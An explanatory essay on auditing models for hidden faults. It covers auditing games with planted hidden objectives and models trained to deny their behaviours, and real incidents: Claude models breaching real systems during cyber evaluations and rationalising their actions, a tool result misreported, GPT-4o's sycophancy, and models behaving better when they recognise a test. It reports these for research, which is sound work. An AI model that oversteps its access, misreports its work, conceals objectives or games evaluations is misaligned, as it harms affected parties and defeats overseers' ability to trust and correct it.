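In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of bug in image classifiers. Some classifiers were trained on pictures whose backgrounds revealed the correct label, some were trained on mislabelled pictures, and some had part of their learned weights replaced with random numbers. Attribution maps exposed the background bug but did not conclusively identify the mislabelled training pictures. Some attribution methods also missed the randomised weights, as they had in the earlier randomisation checks.

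The researchers then asked people to judge classifiers from their predictions and attribution maps. Participants failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right. Users may miss a bug even when a map contains evidence of it.

The source tag in the horse photographs was an easy case because anyone could see it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested harder cases. They trained models to rely on artificial signals and asked whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know the signal. Input attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples were all ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The attributions also indicated that some models depended on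 a signal they did not use.

Garrett and Rudin expect people to catch more errors when a model is readable. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model combined its inputs, while others saw only its estimate. People who saw a simple, readable model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Readability alone evidently doesn't make people catch errors, though a defence lawyer with weeks to study one client's sentence might do better than a volunteer working through a series of apartments.

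### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted a general objective in the model, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. It also acted on the other five, which suggests it had learned the general objective as well as 47 separate habits.

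Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using a mixture of questioning, data searches and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The fourth could only question the model and failed. It is unclear from the game whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools in earlier experiments like these worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

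Human teams are expensive, and each can play only once because it then knows the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the game with AI agents. The agents could succeed when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford paper, but failed when the SAE was trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on the model's own data is essentially a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

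### Finding the objective without the training data

An engineer may not have the training data, or the data may not show an obvious source of the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text, would let an agent find the model's objective in such cases. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no information about the original game. They trained the NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on general text only.

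To win, the agent had to show in its report that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models. Noticing that the model put chocolate in recipes was not enough. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer, and found descriptions of the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases.

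This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. If an engineer ran it 20 times, and each run independently had a 15% chance of success, she would have a 96% chance of getting at least one correct report. But about 17 of the 20 reports would be wrong, and she would need another test to identify the correct ones.

The experiment also favoured the NLA in ways that a real investigation would not. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models, and an engineer facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also thought that the earlier grading rules gave too little credit to reports based on the model's activations, so they added a clause that credited such evidence. The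 change may be fair, but it rewards the kind of evidence that NLAs supply. Two of the researchers checked the grader against their own judgments of 22 reports.

In other runs, the agents could search the training data. The NLA raised their success rate when they had all of it, but gave no benefit when they had only the pretraining text, which contained the Oxford documents. Agents with only the pretraining text did better than those with all the data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, while agents with all the data tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training and to search there. The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions. The NLA also did little to help agents find more of the model's individual habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already found to the common cause.

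### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one model may not work on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one version invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it.

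The resulting models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some models only to imitate answers with the confessions removed, and others with a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession produced 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and at the end of each run it made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

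| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

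The three best tools are *black-box* tools, meaning they don't require access to the model's internals. The first uses text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside its usual chat format. In the second, the model writes what a user might say next. The third forces the model's answer to begin with words that the agent picks. A helper, which is another language model, writes many different prompts for the technique being used and returns all the results.

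*White-box* tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had imitated non-confessing answers but had not gone through KTO. On these, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the KTO models, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the best of the white-box tools, while SAEs helped little on any type of model. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and gone through KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none added more than 2.1 points.

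So black-box questioning did better on average than looking inside the models, though white-box tools helped in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which surfaced features related to AI governance. An activation oracle raised the figure to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue.

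Some tools failed because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE returned features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The scores therefore measure how useful each tool was to this particular agent, and a more capable agent might get more out of the same features.

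The scoring is also generous because wrong guesses carry no penalty. A successful list of ten might still leave an engineer with nine wrong guesses to rule out. Small differences between tools mean little, because the 896 runs for each tool cover only 14 behaviours. The agent scored slightly lower overall with Petri's transcripts than with chat alone. It found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 with chat, but found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. A different selection of behaviours could have put Petri's transcripts ahead.

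Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such models are hard to spot because a weak answer looks like ordinary incompetence.

### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

If the fault came from fine-tuning, an auditor can compare the model before and after. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap did this neuron by neuron to look for the neurons behind trained behaviours. They examined models with hidden triggers, emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions that the neurons had already learned in pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

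Comparing a model with an earlier version can expose a fault only if the earlier version lacks it. If fine-tuning raised the sentencing model's *w* from 1/3 to 5/6, the engineer can find the change by comparing the models from before and after fine-tuning. But if the model had already learned *w* = 5/6 from general legal text, both versions have the fault and the comparison won't expose it.

Another approach is to train the model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. Anthropic introduced a method for this, *introspection adapters*, in April 2026. The adapters worked on models that researchers had fine-tuned in very different ways, which matters because success on AuditBench depended heavily on the training method.

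### Eight engineers and an image model

People still do much of the debugging, and an automated benchmark can't show how they use these tools. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The faults were already in CLIP rather than planted for the study, and Labarta and colleagues chose images that exposed them. In one task, words written across a picture overrode what it showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status.

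The participants first saw only a ranked list of SAE features, with descriptions and attribution scores. They then received a control that could reduce any feature to zero or double it. Seven of the eight identified the problem with written words, and all eight identified the gender bias. All eight corrected both faults by steering, even when they had not identified the fault or the feature responsible.

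Corrections made without a diagnosis are somewhat suspect, because the software displayed the true label and a participant could turn features down until the model predicted it. A correction found this way may work for only one picture. Participants raised this risk and also warned that corrections could change other predictions. Most of them used the tool sensibly, however. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded to changes, rather than on how plausible the explanation sounded.

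The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't measure how much steering helped. Everyone worked first without steering and then with it, so practice may account for some of the improvement in their reasoning, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Still, seven of the eight had never used steering before, and they learned to test their guesses with it in sessions of about 40 minutes.

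### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that this can leave traces in the model's activations clear enough for simple tools to reveal what the examples were about. The tools worked less well when the researchers mixed in unrelated training data. Faults that arise in ordinary training may leave even fainter traces, so tests with planted faults may overstate how well the tools work.

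Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all versions showed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk might have been easier to diagnose.

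In the most realistic version, the researchers altered part of the data from the stage of original training in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. They did no extra fine-tuning at the end. They also trained other models to imitate the answers of models with a quirk. They then applied four white-box tools, including activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, mostly on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

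The tools' success varied widely among models that behaved alike. The realistic versions were often among the hardest to diagnose, and the imitators were generally much harder than the rest. Otherwise, which training methods made diagnosis harder depended on the quirk, the tool and the original model. These models have only about a billion weights, and the tools might work better on larger ones, but size cannot explain the differences between versions of the same model.

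The way a fault is planted can also favour black-box tools. To plant over-reliance with synthetic documents, researchers would train the sentencing model on thousands of documents saying that it follows guidance too closely. The model might then repeat those claims when asked to continue raw text. This probably helps explain why text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on AuditBench's document-trained models. A model that learned *w* = 5/6 from judges' decisions would not have read such documents.

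The NLA result has a similar weakness. The Oxford documents taught the model that its habits were examples of reward-model bias, and the NLA found that description in the model's activations. A model that copied its over-reliance from judges may never represent the idea that it relies on the guidance too much. An NLA could then describe the guidance and the facts correctly without mentioning the over-reliance.

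Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The sentencing model would return 54 months to anyone who submitted the file, whereas AuditBench's models had learned to deny their faults. Their makers wanted to imitate a future model that hides its misbehaviour, so the low scores on the KTO models may understate how often investigators would find ordinary bugs. Some natural faults do come from a narrow set of bad examples, and faults planted by fine-tuning imitate these reasonably well. For example, malformed training data led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in Russian.

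If a tool fails on a fault that has left unusually clear traces, it will probably also fail on faults with fainter traces. A success is weaker evidence, because the tool may depend on those clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which models' faults most resemble those of future systems.

Researchers could instead test tools on natural faults whose causes are already known, as Labarta and colleagues did with CLIP. This avoids the artificial training but introduces a different bias, because such a test would leave out faults that existing methods cannot find.

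## Investigations of real failures at AI companies

When a model fails because of a fault nobody planted, investigators have no known cause to check their explanation against, so they have to argue for one from several kinds of evidence. AI companies have published a handful of such investigations.

### English prompts, Russian answers

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic looked for the cause before releasing the model. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that was entirely in English but mentioned vodka, so the word "vodka" seemed the obvious cause.

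The researchers ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) over the message to turn the model's activations into text. The descriptions mentioned Russian at points in the message before the word "vodka". In a counterfactual test, the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian, which is consistent with the descriptions.

They then took five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted the languages named in the NLA descriptions. In each conversation, the descriptions named the language of the eventual answer well before the answer began and hardly ever named other foreign languages. A general tendency of the NLA to mention foreign languages would not explain this pattern. The model seemed to give too much weight to the idea that the user's first language was not English.

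That suggested someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for fine-tuning but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the original language from small clues in the English. The researchers later found training data like this.

A few bad pairs can cause frequent errors on certain prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 English prompts in the training data has a Russian answer, and that a certain phrase appears in half of those prompts but in only 1 in 1,000 of the others. A model that has learned these frequencies will answer in Russian about a third of the time when a prompt contains the phrase, and about once in 2,000 prompts otherwise. An engineer testing it on ordinary prompts would probably miss the fault.

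The malformed pairs are the best evidence in this case, because anyone with access to the data can check them without trusting the NLA. But finding them doesn't prove that they caused all of the switching. To show that, the researchers would have to correct the answers, retrain the model, and see whether the switching stopped, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini's date confusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

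They might also have found the pairs without an NLA, by writing a program to flag every example whose prompt and answer were in different languages. But someone would have had to think of writing that program, and it would also have flagged legitimate translation exercises. An activation oracle would also have needed someone to ask the right question, whereas the NLA's output mentioned Russian without anyone asking about it.

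NLAs helped researchers investigate another fault that came from training data. Opus 4.6 would repeatedly give a wrong answer, such as 48, to a maths problem, although its working kept reaching the correct answer, 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems paired with wrong answers, and they used the NLA to check this.

### A tool result that the model ignored

Automated tests of Opus 4.6 before its release also showed that the model sometimes ignored a software tool's output when it was surprising. In one test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

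This is the sentencing model's fault in reverse. If *f* is the model's own answer and *g* is the tool's, the output *f* + *w*(*g* − *f*) is 491 only when *w* is zero. The arithmetic was right, but the user had asked for the tool's result and got the model's own answer. The same behavior would be dangerous with a tool that looked up a bank balance, which no model can work out for itself.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and had then reverted to that stored answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem. The model's final answer drew on both the stored result and the tool's result, but more strongly on the stored one.

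It is less clear whether the model meant to deceive. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to hide it. That conclusion relies on the absence of deception from the earlier descriptions, and NLAs can miss things. In a separate blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA descriptions of the neighbouring words didn't mention the suspicion.

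The investigation explained the mechanism with good evidence, but the paper describes no repair. An engineer would still have to decide how much a model should rely on a tool result that contradicts its own answer. A model trained to accept every tool result would repeat 492 without comment, which is hardly better than the original behavior, so she would want it to report both numbers.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

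OpenAI traced one of its best-known failures largely by examining what had changed in training. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

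The sentencing model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the main reward falls as (*w* − 1/3)² grows, so training settles on the intended *w* = 1/3. The developers then add an equally weighted reward from reviewers who like sentences that match the guidance, which falls as (*w* − 1)² grows. The total reward is now highest at *w* = 2/3, and the defendant gets 48 months instead of 36. The cause lies in the rewards, so searching the case files would not reveal it.

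The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company released the update. It has since said that such behavioural problems will be grounds for blocking a release.

Restoring the earlier version fixed the problem without a diagnosis, though it depended on having a good version to restore. It also confirmed that something in the update was responsible, but it couldn't show which change caused the fault or whether several had to be combined. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different combinations of the changes, and its account gives no results from such a comparison. Its explanation is plausible, but less evidence supports it than supports the decision to withdraw the update.

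### Four incidents and a withdrawn explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, gave them access.

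Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation, so the company said the models appeared to have attacked real targets believing they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic took this back in a much longer assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

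The July search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, first for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

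The misconfigured environment was the immediate cause of all four, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. The fourth also involved a fault in Anthropic's testing software. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

But an open connection doesn't explain why the models carried on when the evidence showed they were dealing with real systems, so Anthropic's investigators studied three of the incidents in depth.

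They began with Claude Mythos 5, the case that worried them most. They showed each tool result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but the context had biased its interpretation.

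The investigators then edited the transcripts and ran the models again from the edited point, which is a counterfactual test on a whole conversation.

| Model | Edit that changed little | Edit that stopped the original course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | An instruction that access was prohibited |
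| Internal research model | A neutral sentence added to its reasoning | A sentence added to its reasoning saying that the environment was real |

At one decision point, Mythos 5 said that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, which rose to about 88% when the signs of reality were stronger. It went ahead in about 45% of runs in both cases. Its stated belief that everything was simulated therefore can't have been the main cause of its actions there, although an engineer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it was.

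Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the model's rate of engagement from 69% to 23%, and the explicit instruction cut it to zero. The two models had done similar harm but needed different corrections.

However, the investigators restarted each model partway through a transcript, so it may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing its earlier behavior. This tendency was strong in Mythos 5. When the investigators reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed the reminder.

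### What internal readings added

The investigators also used NLAs and the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, to test whether Mythos 5's activations showed unstated doubt that it was in a simulation. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The NLA descriptions indicated a real environment for 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated.

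Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts. The NLA figure may be even weaker evidence than that. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 could tell that most of the tool results came from real systems, so the NLA's verbaliser might have recognised a genuine web page for itself from what the activation contained. Its description would then be true, but would not show whether the model under study had any doubts.

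The NLAs also described some of the models' answers to later questions as rationalisations. They did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. The internal research model often wrote that it would never proceed against a real target, then continued by arguing that its target wasn't real. The investigators found a consistent sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and none in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

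Anthropic points out an innocent reading of the descriptions. A model that writes an argument for continuing is literally "building a justification for continuing", whatever its motive. The comparison can't rule out this reading, because answers in which the model stopped contain no such argument.

The simpler experiments were more informative here, because editing a transcript showed what changed a model's behaviour, while the internal readings gave only hints of what it might have believed. Anthropic's investigators say they still trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet written reasoning had misled them in July, and it could mislead an automated monitor too. One of their monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50% when they hid the model's reasoning from it.

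### The search for a cause in training

The investigators called the main fault *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. They looked for its origin in training but did not find a single root cause.

They did find milder examples. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes were computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that its surroundings were simulated, but it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. However, such episodes became rarer as training went on, which would be unexpected if the rewards were directly teaching the habit.

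A better lead came from the choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Staff found the version without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

To test the effect of such tasks, the investigators resumed training from a midway checkpoint and included more of them. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the retrained model 2.8. This is good evidence that the tasks reduce the fault, but weaker evidence that omitting them caused it, because the retrained model had a broader set of tasks than the set Anthropic dropped. The released model's training also differed in that it penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

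In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still somewhat more often than older models. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

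### Why two research teams changed their priorities

These incidents help explain why Anthropic's interpretability team, which had moved away from trying to decompose whole networks, now gives priority to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey said in December 2026 that models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that the company needed to investigate such cases and explain them to the public. The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of the context influenced its decision, and interpretability researchers already study both.

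Lindsey's other main reason is that written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported a related decline in GPT-6 Astra. If models do more of their reasoning internally, investigators will need tools that read activations directly.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, for a different reason. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that its members were disappointed with the progress of attempts, including their own, to reverse-engineer networks completely. Most existing techniques struggled with large models, long chains of thought and models that act as agents. The team decided to try the simplest methods first and to judge its work by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal.

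Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than anything they got from sparse autoencoders, which the field had studied for years.

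DeepMind's team was reacting to research that had produced useful results too slowly, while Anthropic's team was reacting to failures that needed explaining. Their positions are close in practice because both accept that a partial understanding of a model can be enough to act on. The September assessment mostly supports DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods. The language-switching case suggests not applying that advice too strictly, since the idea that led to the data came from the elaborate tool.

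The risk is that the next useful tool may come from research with no obvious application. Neither team has ruled out such research. DeepMind's team describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

### Which investigations become public

Companies choose which of their investigations to publish, which limits what others can infer from them. The paper that introduced NLAs reported the language-switching and tool-call cases, and the researchers had good reason to pick cases in which NLAs had helped. Outsiders can't tell how many times NLAs didn't help. These cases show that the method can work on a real fault, but not how often it does.

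This objection applies less to the September assessment, because it reports a failed search for a root cause and corrects the company's earlier explanation. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation, including permission for employees to share confidential information.

Outsiders sometimes report a failure before the company does. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery before OpenAI explained it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August from its own tests of Mythos 5. But outsiders usually can't trace a failure to its cause, because they don't have the model's weights or training data.

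Fully open models are an exception because outsiders can check the findings. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data and methods along with its models, described one such investigation in September 2026. The interpretability company Goodfire used Ai2's materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes that kept the broader improvements from that stage of training. Anyone can examine the same examples, but only Anthropic can examine the mismatched translations behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers.
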